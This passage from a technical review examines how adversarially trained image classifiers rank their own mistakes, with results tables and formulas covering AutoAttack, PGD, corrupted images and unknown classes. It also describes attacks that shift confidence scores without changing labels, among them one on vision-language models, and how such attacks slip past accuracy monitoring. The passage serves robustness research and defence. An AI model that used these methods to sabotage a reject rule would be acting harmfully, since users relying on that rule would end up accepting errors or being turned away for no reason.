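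| Method and images | Accuracy | AUGRC | Part from e²/2 | Part from ranking | Recomputed AUROC | Published AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT, clean | 85.11% | 2.79 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| IKL-AT, clean | 85.04% | 3.48 | 1.12 | 2.36 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Plain AT, AutoAttack | 51.63% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| IKL-AT, AutoAttack | 56.18% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 | 0.932 | 0.932 |

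These results come from applying the formula to published means over three seeds. The formula is not linear, so this introduces a small error, but the results are within about 0.001 of the AUROC values in the paper's supplement.

On clean images, the two methods have almost the same accuracy, so nearly all of the difference in AUGRC comes from ranking. A random mistake gets a higher score than a random correct answer 19% of the time with IKL-AT and 13% with plain adversarial training. The AUROC gap is about five points, while the standard deviation across seeds is below one point for both methods.

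Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT is more robust and has the lower AUGRC, but its score is worse at ranking mistakes below correct answers. Its higher accuracy reduces AUGRC by 2.10 points, and its worse ranking adds back half of that, 1.05 points. With Cutout and AugMix, the worse ranking cancels almost all of the gain from accuracy, and the two methods' AUGRC values differ by less than 0.1 points.

The formula also explains why robust accuracy and AUGRC are closely correlated under attack. When nearly half of the answers are wrong, e²/2 makes up most of AUGRC (95% for plain adversarial training and 85% for IKL-AT), so AUGRC mostly repeats what robust accuracy already measures. The correlation between robust accuracy and AUROC under AutoAttack is only about −0.2 across the six methods.

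Worse ranking matters less on CIFAR-100. With the large network and basic augmentation, IKL-AT has a slightly lower AUROC than plain adversarial training (0.807 against 0.828 on clean images, and 0.972 against 0.980 under AutoAttack), but it is about 4.5 points more accurate on clean images and 3.2 points under attack. Its AUGRC is lower in both settings, so it is the better selective classifier overall.

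These AUROC values contradict Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that under attack "uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions". They base this on the three methods with low coverage at 5% risk, but those methods have AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93 under AutoAttack, and 0.5 would mean no separation. If the risk is selective risk, IKL-AT rejects about 97% of its mistakes at 23% coverage. Its coverage is low because 45% of its answers are wrong, and a threshold strict enough to reject nearly all of them also rejects about 60% of the correct answers.

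### Why the ranking looks better under AutoAttack

In the table, both methods have a higher AUROC under attack than on clean images. This is probably because of how AutoAttack selects and alters images, not because the attack makes the scores more informative.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one (FAB) that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one (Square Attack) that makes random changes without using the network's gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the current standard version, in which FAB and one of the PGD attacks target particular wrong classes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

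The standard implementation copies the original images and skips those the network already misclassifies, since they have no correct prediction to flip. Each attack then runs only on the images the network still classifies correctly. An altered image replaces the original only if the network misclassifies it, so an image that survives all four attacks stays unaltered and keeps its clean score.

For plain adversarial training with basic augmentation, this procedure alters only 33.5% of the images. It doesn't alter the 51.6% that no attack can break or the 14.9% that the network got wrong from the start.

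This selection can raise AUROC. After the attack, the only correct answers left are those that no attack could break, and the network is usually confident about them. Many of the borderline correct answers, whose low scores hurt the ranking on clean images, have become mistakes. An invented example with 1,000 images shows the effect:

| Group | Images | Clean score | Score under AutoAttack | Score if every image is attacked |
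|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and never broken | 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Correct until attacked | 350 | 0.50 | 0.50 (now wrong) | 0.50 (now wrong) |
| Wrong from the start | 150 | 0.45 for half, 0.55 for half | unchanged | 0.65 |
| **AUROC** | | **0.79** | **1.00** | **0.70** |

In this example, AutoAttack turns 350 correct answers into mistakes without changing any scores, and AUROC rises from 0.79 to 1. If the attack instead alters every image, it also lowers the scores of the correct answers it can't turn into mistakes and raises the scores of the existing mistakes. AUROC then falls below its value on clean images.

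A plain PGD test usually alters every image, and the benchmark's PGD results fit this account. The next table lists the published AUROC for all six methods on CIFAR-10, with the large network and basic augmentation.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 51.63% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 0.777 |
| AT-AWP | 53.57% | 0.851 | 0.966 | 0.765 |
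| TRADES | 52.92% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.777 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.782 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.777 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.35% | 0.801 | 0.932 | 0.766 |

Every method has its highest AUROC under AutoAttack and its lowest under PGD. For plain adversarial training, a random mistake scores higher than a random correct answer 2.5% of the time under AutoAttack and 22% under PGD.

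PGD reduces accuracy less than AutoAttack does, leaving plain adversarial training with 54.42% of its answers correct, compared with 51.63%. But the reject rule performs worse under PGD, with an AUGRC of 15.92% against 12.32% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is designed to find the worst case for the label, and these results show that this need not be the worst case for a reject rule.

The ranking advantage of plain adversarial training over IKL-AT also disappears under PGD. With AutoAugment it reverses, with an AUROC of 0.756 for IKL-AT and 0.696 for plain adversarial training. The more robust method therefore ranks its mistakes worse on clean images and under AutoAttack, but not under PGD.

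For the large network with all four augmentations, plain adversarial training and AT-AWP rank mistakes below correct answers more reliably on clean CIFAR-10 images than the other four methods do. These two methods train directly on the labels of attacked images. The other four may do worse because they penalise any change between the clean and attacked probabilities, whether or not the prediction is correct, which also rewards a network for staying equally confident in a mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's own method, EV-AT, uses a similar penalty and ranks mistakes almost as well as plain adversarial training.

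### What AutoAttack does not test

AutoAttack measures whether an attacker can make a correct answer wrong. It runs four attacks in sequence, and once one of them makes the model misclassify an image, the later attacks skip that image. The successful attack may still finish its remaining steps, which raise the loss and can make the wrong answer more confident. But none of the four attacks searches for the altered image with the lowest entropy, and AutoAttack doesn't compare successful alterations to keep the most confident one.

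It also leaves out changes that raise the score of an existing mistake, or lower the score of a correct answer without flipping its label. For plain adversarial training with basic augmentation, the images that could be changed in these ways are the two thirds that AutoAttack leaves unaltered.

PGD makes some of these changes as a side effect. Raising the loss for the correct label tends to lower the scores of correct answers and can make existing mistakes more confident, but PGD doesn't directly optimize the entropy or use the threshold. An attacker who targets the score directly could still use the PGD images if they found nothing more damaging, so these networks would have an AUROC of about 0.78 at best against such an attacker.

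## Can an attacker change the score without changing the answer?

An attacker who targets the score directly can damage the ranking far more than PGD does. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that tiny changes to images can almost completely reverse an ordinary network's ranking without changing any predicted label. Researchers disagree about how well adversarial training protects against this. The evidence suggests that it protects partly, but the main studies measure different things, and some of their measures are of little use for judging a reject rule.

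### How the attack works

For each image, the attacker finds the direction in which each colour value must change to raise the score of the predicted class. If the prediction is wrong, the attacker takes a small step in that direction. If it is correct, the attacker steps the opposite way:

correct prediction: x′ = x − ε × sign(∇s(x))

wrong prediction: x′ = x + ε × sign(∇s(x))

Here s is the confidence score, ∇s is its gradient with respect to the image, and ε is the step size. If the step changes the predicted label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt fails. Correctly classified images therefore move towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and misclassified images move away from it.

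Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ResNet50, which has 76.01% accuracy on ImageNet. In the white-box version, where the attacker knows the network's weights, a starting step of 0.005 (with colour values between 0 and 1) raised AURC from 69.9 to 555.4 (in thousandths) without changing the accuracy.

A short calculation shows how bad 555.4 is. Suppose that a network has error rate e and ranks every mistake above every correct answer. Its selective risk is then 100% up to a coverage of e, and e/c at any higher coverage c. The area under this curve is

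worst AURC = e + e × ln(1/e)

With e = 0.2399, the worst possible value is 582 thousandths, while a random ranking would give 240. The attacked score reached about 95% of the worst value, so it was far worse than a random ranking.

SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject, did no better. The VGG16 version answers 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, with a selective risk of 0.67%. An attack on the reject output raised the risk to 7.72%, and an attack on the ordinary softmax score raised it to 8.29%. The network gets 6.46% of all images wrong, so its selective risk at this coverage can't exceed 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. It rejected about 92% of its mistakes before the attacks and accepted practically all of them afterwards.

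Averaging several networks helps only against the smallest changes. With a step of 0.0005, the attack raised AURC to 269 for a single ResNet50 and to 134 for an ensemble of ten. With a step of 0.005, it raised the ensemble's AURC to 511. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports similar weaknesses in Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights. Small changes to images substantially shifted the entropy of these networks' predictions.

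### Why small changes suffice and accuracy monitoring fails

To flip a label, an attacker has to move an image across the decision boundary, and any smaller change achieves nothing. An attack on the confidence ranking doesn't have to move an image that far. It does some damage as soon as one wrong answer overtakes one correct answer in confidence, and larger changes do more. In the ResNet50 test, the average step after halving was 0.0022, or about 0.6 of one colour level, whereas the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 labels is 8 levels.

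Many changes this small would disappear if someone saved the image in an ordinary file, which stores only whole levels. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed that an attack can survive this rounding when larger changes are allowed. They attacked models that answer questions about images, allowed changes of up to 8 levels, and saved each altered image in whole levels before testing it. They required the complete answer to stay identical. The seven confidence scores they tested had a median AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack, the median was 0.09 or lower for every model and benchmark.

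Accuracy monitoring misses attacks that change only the score, because the predicted labels stay the same. It would detect an attack that changes labels, and that attack might fail anyway, because an image just past the decision boundary tends to have a low score and the system may reject it.

In Galil and El-Yaniv's lending example, the lender monitors its model's accuracy while an attacker steers the lender towards applicants who will default. However, a lender usually learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan, so the error rate it can observe is close to the selective risk, which does rise under the attack. Monitoring that rate would reveal the problem, but only after borrowers had started to default.

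Software that detects altered images can also be less reliable when an attack targets confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested three such detectors. On CIFAR-100, one of them was right 98% of the time against an ordinary attack on labels, but only 65.5% of the time against a version that targeted confidence, compared with 50% for guessing. On images of German traffic signs, though, the same detector was right more than 98% of the time against white-box attacks of both kinds.

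### What the attacker needs to know

The attack as described requires the network's weights and the correct label of every image, and a real attacker may have neither. To attack without the weights, Galil and El-Yaniv computed the steps on a substitute, an ensemble of ten other ResNet50 networks, and used the target only to check its predicted labels. With a step of 0.005, this raised the target ResNet50's AURC to 437. The AURC reached only 185 to 237 for four targets with other architectures, so the attack works best when the substitute resembles the target.

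An attacker also doesn't need the correct labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated a high clean score as a sign that the answer was correct, so they lowered high scores and raised low ones. For the two scores they could test fairly, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than chance. The method works because the original score is informative. If its AUROC is 0.8, completely reversing its ranking of the answers gives an AUROC of 0.2.

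### The first test of adversarial training

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked an EfficientNetB0 network trained adversarially with AdvProp, and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. The table gives AURC in thousandths under the white-box attack, with the worst possible values calculated from the formula above.

| Starting step, in colour levels | Ordinary EfficientNetB0 | AdvProp EfficientNetB0 |
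|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.13 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| 1.3 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Worst possible | 558 | 574 |

An attack step of 1.3 levels raises both networks' AURC to about 99% of its worst possible value. AdvProp's AURC is higher only because the network is slightly less accurate (76.56% against 77.67%), which raises its worst case. AdvProp helps at 0.13 levels, because the attack adds 71 to its AURC, compared with 222 for the ordinary network. "No significant protection" is therefore a fair description only for the larger step.

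More importantly, Xie, Tan and colleagues designed AdvProp to raise accuracy on ordinary images, not to defend against attacks (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019). The network learns from clean and attacked images together, but normalises them with separate sets of statistics. After training, the developer discards the set for attacked images. When Xie and colleagues trained a larger EfficientNet only on attacked images, as a defender would, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. AdvProp avoids this loss, so the test by Galil and El-Yaniv is weak evidence about networks whose developers accepted lower clean accuracy in return for robustness.

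Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training prepares a network for the wrong attacks, because it concentrates on changes to the input that are large enough to cross the decision boundary. They suggest training on smaller changes, or on their own attack.

### How far an attacker can move a robust model's uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues tested models that are robust in the usual sense, the 23 RobustBench models whose calibration they also measured on clean images. They ran two attacks on every image. The over-confidence attack makes the predicted class as probable as possible, and the under-confidence attack pushes the probabilities towards equality. Neither requires the correct label. The distance between the two results is the uncertainty span:

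span(x) = H(x + δ↑) − H(x + δ↓)

Here H is the entropy of the class probabilities, and δ↑ and δ↓ are the changes that raise and lower it most. Any attack on the entropy within the same limit must end in this range, including one that raises some scores and lowers others. Ledda and colleagues used PGD with 150 steps and allowed changes of 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

They concluded that adversarial training makes uncertainty more robust without any special defence. Part of their argument is that, with two classes, entropy is highest exactly at the decision boundary, so if no allowed change can flip the label, none can raise the entropy to its maximum. However, this rules out only the extreme case, where the score falls to 0.50. If the threshold is 0.8, an attacker who wants a correct answer rejected only has to lower its score from 0.90 to 0.79.

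The rest of the argument relies on robust models being under-confident. They start with higher entropy, so an attacker has to raise their confidence more to make them over-confident. The signed ECE results seem to support this. After the over-confidence attack, only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were over-confident (negative signed ECE), and one of those in each group was already over-confident before the attack.

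But the sign depends heavily on where a model started. The over-confidence attack reinforces the predicted label, so accuracy should stay the same, and the fall in signed ECE equals the rise in the average score:

| Model | Signed ECE, clean | Signed ECE after over-confidence attack | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model C2 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 model C4 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
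| ImageNet model I1 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet model I5 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The attack raised the average scores of C2 and C4 equally. C2 stayed under-confident only because its scores were much too low before the attack. Those low scores protect a system that keeps a fixed threshold such as 0.8, but it would also reject many of C2's correct answers even without an attack. A designer who lowers the threshold to restore coverage loses that protection.

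A related weakness of the uncertainty span is that it shrinks when a model's probabilities become flatter, even if no accept-or-reject decision changes. In the two-class example, adversarial training lowered a score from 0.90 to 0.74. If an attacker can then lower it to 0.54, the fall is 0.20. Rescaling with the temperature that restores 0.74 to 0.90 turns 0.54 into 0.58, so the fall grows to 0.32. The attacker has gained no power, because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. A small span may therefore mean only that a model's scores are close together.

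This may explain why C2, the most under-confident of the CIFAR-10 models, has the second-smallest average span (0.335), although its robust accuracy is only 52%. A model with 64% robust accuracy has the largest span, 0.920. Without the model that has the smallest span, the correlation between robust accuracy and span on CIFAR-10 is about −0.4, so robust accuracy is a poor guide to how far an attacker can move the uncertainty.

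### A model that misleads the attack

The smallest average span was 0.149, for a CIFAR-10 model based on a neural ODE, a network that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The under-confidence attack left its signed ECE at −0.01, and the over-confidence attack lowered it only to −0.05.

Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable. Networks of this kind are known for obfuscated gradients, which don't lead PGD towards the most harmful changes, so the attack can fail even when harmful changes exist. AutoAttack also relies partly on gradients and gives unreliable results for this model. The best known estimate of the model's robust accuracy, 64.20%, comes from a transfer attack, which creates altered images on a different network and then tries them on the target.

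The transfer attack also gives a more direct reason to doubt the span. It lowers accuracy from 93.73% to 64.20%, so it flips the label on about 30% of all images. If the output changes continuously between the clean image and the attacked one, two classes must tie for first place somewhere along the way. The highest probability at that point is at most 0.5, so the entropy is at least 0.69. An effective under-confidence attack could therefore reach 0.69 on about 30% of the images, which alone contributes about 0.20 to the average upper end of the range. Because the model's clean entropy is very low, an average span of 0.149 is hard to reconcile with that 0.20.

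Any test that relies on a particular attack has this problem, because a small measured span may only mean that the attack was weak. A certified bound would avoid it because it covers every change within the limit.

### Calibration attacks and defences against them

Obadinma and colleagues provide what the other two studies lack: an ordinary network and a standard adversarially trained one, tested under the same attack. They define four calibration attacks, all of which keep the predicted label:

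- **The under-confidence attack** lowers every score.
- **The over-confidence attack** raises every score.
- **The maximum miscalibration attack** lowers the scores of correct predictions and raises those of wrong ones, like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack.
- **The random confidence attack** moves each score towards a random target, so the scores look plausible but mean little.

The maximum miscalibration attack is named for the ECE it could reach in theory. If accuracy is q and there are K classes, a perfect attack gives correct predictions a score of almost 1/K and wrong ones a score of 1. The ECE is then q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q), or 1 − q/K. For a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, this is 0.99. The actual attack had no access to the weights and a limited number of attempts, but it raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.606. The table compares this result with several defences.

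| CIFAR-100 model | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| ResNet-50, training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| ResNet-50, compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| RobustBench model by Gowal and colleagues | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |
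| RobustBench model by Rebuffi and colleagues | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

Adversarial training reduces the error under attack by about 30% but lowers accuracy by nine points. Training on the calibration attacks protects less. The same is true of ResNet-50 on the other two datasets. After the attack, its ECE is 0.264 with calibration-attack training and 0.079 with adversarial training on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and 0.324 and 0.160 on the traffic signs. The images used in calibration-attack training may be too easy, because none of them crosses the decision boundary. Sournac and colleagues train on a different attack, which maximizes the change in the outputs that determine both label and confidence, whether or not the label flips.

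Compression scaling only moves low scores into a higher and narrower range after the network has produced them. If the mapping keeps the scores in order, it doesn't repair the ranking, even though compression scaling looks like the best defence for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

The ECE can nevertheless fall a great deal. Suppose a classifier with 88% accuracy has all its scores between 0.8 and 1, and an attacker reverses the ranking, giving every mistake a score of 1 and every correct answer a score of 0.8. The ECE is then 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.2, or about 0.30. The reported 0.218 is lower, so it is compatible with a badly damaged ranking.

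The attack raises the ECE of the two RobustBench models by only 0.11 and 0.02, but their scores were poorly calibrated before the attack. Obadinma and colleagues consider such models unsuitable where calibration matters.

### How far the results conflict

The disagreement is smaller than the conclusions suggest, because the three studies tested different models in different ways.

| | Galil and El-Yaniv | Ledda and colleagues | Obadinma and colleagues |
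|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | One AdvProp network, not built as a defence | 23 RobustBench models | ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, plus three RobustBench models |
| Attack | One gradient step, up to 1.3 colour levels (white-box) | 150 gradient steps, up to 4 or 8 levels | Repeated queries, without the weights |
| Measure | Ranking (AURC) | Entropy span, signed ECE | ECE |
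| Ordinary network for comparison | Yes | No | Yes, except for the RobustBench models |

Galil and El-Yaniv got their negative result on a network not trained to resist attacks. Ledda and colleagues got their positive result on robust models, but they didn't include an ordinary network for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training.

The average score of Obadinma and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 was 0.465 under the under-confidence attack and 0.996 under the over-confidence attack, a difference of 0.53. For the robust CIFAR-10 models, excluding the neural ODE, the signed ECE moved by 0.15 to 0.29. The under-confidence attack on these models could change labels, so some of the movement may come from lost accuracy. The datasets and attacks also differ, and flatter probabilities account for part of the gap. Still, like the ResNet-50 results, this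 rough comparison suggests that adversarial training makes scores harder to move.

This doesn't justify Ledda and colleagues' stronger claim that robust models make a special defence unnecessary. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks. None of the three main studies measured how well a network trained for robustness ranks its own mistakes when a strong attack targets that ranking, although this matters most to a reject rule.

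### Accepted errors and needless rejections

An attacker who raises the scores of wrong predictions can make the system accept errors it would have rejected. Obadinma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign with high confidence and doesn't brake. The system can also be made to reject inputs it could have handled, if the attacker lowers the scores of correct predictions. Ledda and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a diagnostic system uncertain about every patient, so that the hospital orders unnecessary tests.

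An attacker who changes only the score can't get more wrong answers accepted than the model already gives, but that can be enough to make the reject rule harmful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, they found that the system was less accurate with the reject rule than without it.

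Needless rejections can affect far more inputs, because most predictions of a good classifier are correct. The under-confidence attack lowered the average score of the undefended ResNet-50 from 0.916 to 0.465. With that average, at most 58% of inputs can score 0.8 or above, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject at least 42%, although the network classifies 88% of inputs correctly.

Lowering a score is also easier than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions with scores near 0.9, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower the score by about 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it by as much. The softmax function helps explain the difference. With two classes, a score of 0.9 means a gap of 2.2 between the logits. An attacker must shrink that gap by 0.8 to lower the score to 0.8, but widen it by 2.4 to raise the score to 0.99.

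The two harms also call for different monitoring. A surge in rejections immediately lowers coverage, which a team can measure without labels, but accepted errors may go unnoticed until someone checks the answers. An attack that does both at full strength would probably be noticeable, because on ResNet50 it lowers the scores of the 76% of predictions that are correct and raises the scores of only the other 24%, so coverage at a fixed threshold would normally fall. AURC does not show this drop because it averages over all coverages. A careful attacker would keep coverage steady by pushing only as many correct answers below the threshold as mistakes above it.

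Moving the threshold reduces one harm but increases the other. For example, a team that lowers it to deal with a large number of rejections makes it easier for mistakes to get through.

A system's operator can also cause needless rejections deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an operator can make a model uncertain about chosen kinds of input or groups of users, and so deny them service while appearing cautious. Overall figures hardly reveal this if the group is small, because rejecting everyone in a group that makes up 2% of the inputs lowers coverage by at most two percentage points. The paper proposes an audit that checks whether the reported confidence is genuine.

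## Does a rule set on familiar inputs hold for shifted inputs and new attacks?

Robust models' confidence scores rank correct predictions above mistakes almost as well on corrupted images as on clean ones. But the models make more mistakes on corrupted images, so a threshold set on clean images lets more errors through. Both the threshold and the ranking can fail on inputs from unknown classes. Results on attacks not used in training vary by attack, and there is little evidence about input changes larger than those used in training.

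### How a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

On 1,000 clean inputs, the rule with 80% coverage and 1% selective risk accepts 792 of the 900 correct answers (88%) and 8 of the 100 wrong ones (8%). A dirty camera lens might then raise the number of wrong answers to 250. The table shows what the old threshold does if the scores of correct and wrong answers are distributed as before, and what it does if the wrong answers also get higher scores.

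| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 792 of 900 | 8 of 100 | 80% | 1.0% |
| More mistakes, same scores | 660 of 750 | 20 of 250 | 68% | 2.9% |
| More mistakes, with higher scores | 660 of 750 | 50 of 250 | 71% | 7.0% |

In the second row, AUROC is the same as on clean images, because it compares the scores of correct and wrong answers regardless of how many there are of each. The rule still rejects 92% of the mistakes, but there are more of them. A stricter threshold may restore the 1% risk, but the designer needs labelled images from the dirty camera to find it. In the third row, the ranking is also worse, so restoring the risk lowers coverage more.

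A short formula covers all three rows. Let e be the error rate before rejection, w the share of wrong answers accepted, c the share of correct answers accepted, and r the selective risk. Then

r / (1 − r) = e / (1 − e) × w / c

If the score distributions don't change, w and c stay fixed, and the odds that an accepted answer is wrong grow by the same factor as the odds of an error before rejection. Here the odds of an error before rejection rise from 1/9 to 1/3, so both odds triple.

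A cautious threshold leaves some room for accuracy to fall. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) set thresholds for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% accuracy, using 1,000 labelled images and a statistical upper bound on the risk. The bound was conservative because it allowed for having considered 315 candidate rules. With a target risk of 5%, the entropy rule accepted 84.8% of the clean test images, and the network got 2.05% of those wrong. By the formula, accuracy could fall to about 84% before the risk passed 5%, provided the scores kept their distributions. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, this one doesn't cover shifted inputs, and Gogulapati didn't test any.

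### Corrupted images

Real corruptions come close to the second row of the table. Sournac and colleagues also ran their benchmark on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five levels of severity. The next table gives the averages for the large network with basic augmentation, listing the clean value before the corrupted one. EV-AT is Sournac and colleagues' own training method.

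| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 85.1% → 76.1% | 0.868 → 0.851 | 2.79% → 5.58% |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% → 76.0% | 0.851 → 0.829 | 2.96% → 6.00% |
| TRADES | 84.5% → 75.9% | 0.799 → 0.782 | 3.83% → 6.90% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% → 76.6% | 0.810 → 0.791 | 3.58% → 6.49% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% → 76.7% | 0.814 → 0.794 | 3.48% → 6.40% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% → 76.0% | 0.801 → 0.785 | 3.67% → 6.82% |
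| EV-AT | 88.2% → 79.9% | 0.857 → 0.841 | 2.20% → 4.58% |

AUROC falls by only about two points for every method, while AUGRC roughly doubles. According to the AUGRC formula, if plain adversarial training had kept its clean AUROC, the extra mistakes alone would have raised its AUGRC to about 5.3%. The extra mistakes therefore account for about nine tenths of its increase, and the slightly worse ranking accounts for the rest.

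The odds formula gives an estimate of how a threshold chosen on clean images would perform on corrupted ones, which the benchmark doesn't report. For plain adversarial training, the odds of an error rise by a factor of 1.8. A threshold with 1% selective risk on clean images would therefore have a risk of about 1.8% on corrupted images if the score distributions stayed the same. This is an average over all severities, so the worst corruptions would raise the risk more.

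The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar. Plain adversarial training loses almost 11 points of accuracy (60.6% to 50.0%), but its AUROC hardly changes (0.828 to 0.826). Its AUGRC rises from 11.9% to 16.9%.

Good results on corrupted images are a poor predictor of results under attack. With AutoAugment, TRADES-EMFF has the lowest AUGRC of the six existing methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (4.60%) but the second highest under AutoAttack (13.18%).

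The benchmark has no ordinary networks for comparison, but Grabinski and colleagues tested their pairs of robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, at the second-highest severity. On average, the robust networks' confidence separated correct from wrong answers better, but the ordinary networks did better on corruptions that change an image's colours or contrast, such as fog, brightness and saturation. The average over all corruptions can therefore favour the wrong network for a particular corruption, so someone who expects fog would do better to test on foggy images.

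The paper is inconsistent about this result. In its main results and appendix, robust models have the advantage on corruptions, but according to its discussion, the two kinds of network detect their errors equally well. The appendix is more detailed, and its captions support an advantage for robust models on average, with exceptions.

### Unknown classes

A classifier trained on ten classes has to give one of those ten labels to every input. If an input belongs to none of the classes, every label is wrong, and the system can avoid an error only by rejecting the input. A designer can't prepare for this by refitting the rejection threshold on ordinary held-out data, because that data contains no such inputs.

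Ledda and colleagues tested six robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 800 unknown images, which were either handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 classes. They used entropy as the score. AUROC in this test is instead the chance that a random unknown image has higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 image, whether or not the model classifies the CIFAR-10 image correctly. The attack could change each colour value in the unknown images by at most 8 levels.

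| Model | CIFAR-100 classes, no attack | CIFAR-100 classes, attacked | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| C5 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| C6 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| C9 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| C13 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| C14 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

The paper refers to an under-confidence attack in the table's caption but an over-confidence attack in the description of the experiment. The description must be right, because AUROC falls for every model on both datasets, as expected when an attacker makes unknown images look familiar. An under-confidence attack would raise the entropy of the unknown images, which would make them easier to spot and increase AUROC.

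Even without an attack, five of the six models are worse at detecting handwritten digits than new kinds of photograph. Ledda and colleagues suggest that this is because entropy measures uncertainty between the known classes, not unfamiliarity. A photograph of a helicopter shares features with known classes such as aeroplanes, so the model may spread its probability across several labels. A digit needn't resemble several classes, so the model may assign most of the probability to one. C14 doesn't fit this explanation, because it detects digits better than new kinds of photograph.

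C14 also shows how misleading a test without an attack can be. It has the highest AUROC on the new CIFAR-100 classes before the attack and by far the lowest afterwards, when its entropy score has an AUROC of 0.348, below the chance level of 0.5. C4's AUROC falls the least of the six, although the paper singles it out as unusually sensitive to this attack.

These AUROC values may understate how poorly a threshold would work. The paper also reports the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which by the usual convention is the share of unknown images accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones. For the new CIFAR-100 classes without an attack, this rate ranges from 51% for C4 to 70% for C14. With C4 and no attack, the system would accept 7,600 known images and about 410 unknown ones, so unknown classes alone would make about 5% of its accepted answers wrong. With C14 under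 attack, it would accept all 800 unknown images, which would make up 9.5% of its accepted answers. Without any rejection, unknown images would be only 9.1% of the total, so the rule would slightly increase their share.

Ledda and colleagues nevertheless take the results as a sign of robustness, because their earlier work found that small changes to unknown inputs could make an undefended model more certain about them than about any known input. Five of the six models keep some ability to detect the attacked photographs. But the new experiment, like their other tests, doesn't include an undefended model for comparison.

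### A score for several kinds of shift at once

In practice, a system may receive familiar, corrupted and unknown inputs together. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) argue in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that it should reject likely errors of every kind instead of using a separate detector for unusual inputs. Even a perfect detector of unknown classes would accept the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. A detector that rejected everything unusual would reject corrupted images that the classifier gets right.

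They propose replacing the softmax probability with a margin, which they compute from the logits. The simpler version is the gap between the two largest logits:

margin = z₁ − z₂

Here z₁ is the largest logit and z₂ is the second largest. A second version first divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector in the last layer, so it measures distances to the boundaries between classes in the network's internal features.

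Rescaling all the logits can change the order of inputs by softmax score, but not by margin. In the earlier temperature example, the softmax order of inputs A and B depended on the temperature. Their margins are 1 and 1.6, so ranking by margin puts B first at every temperature.

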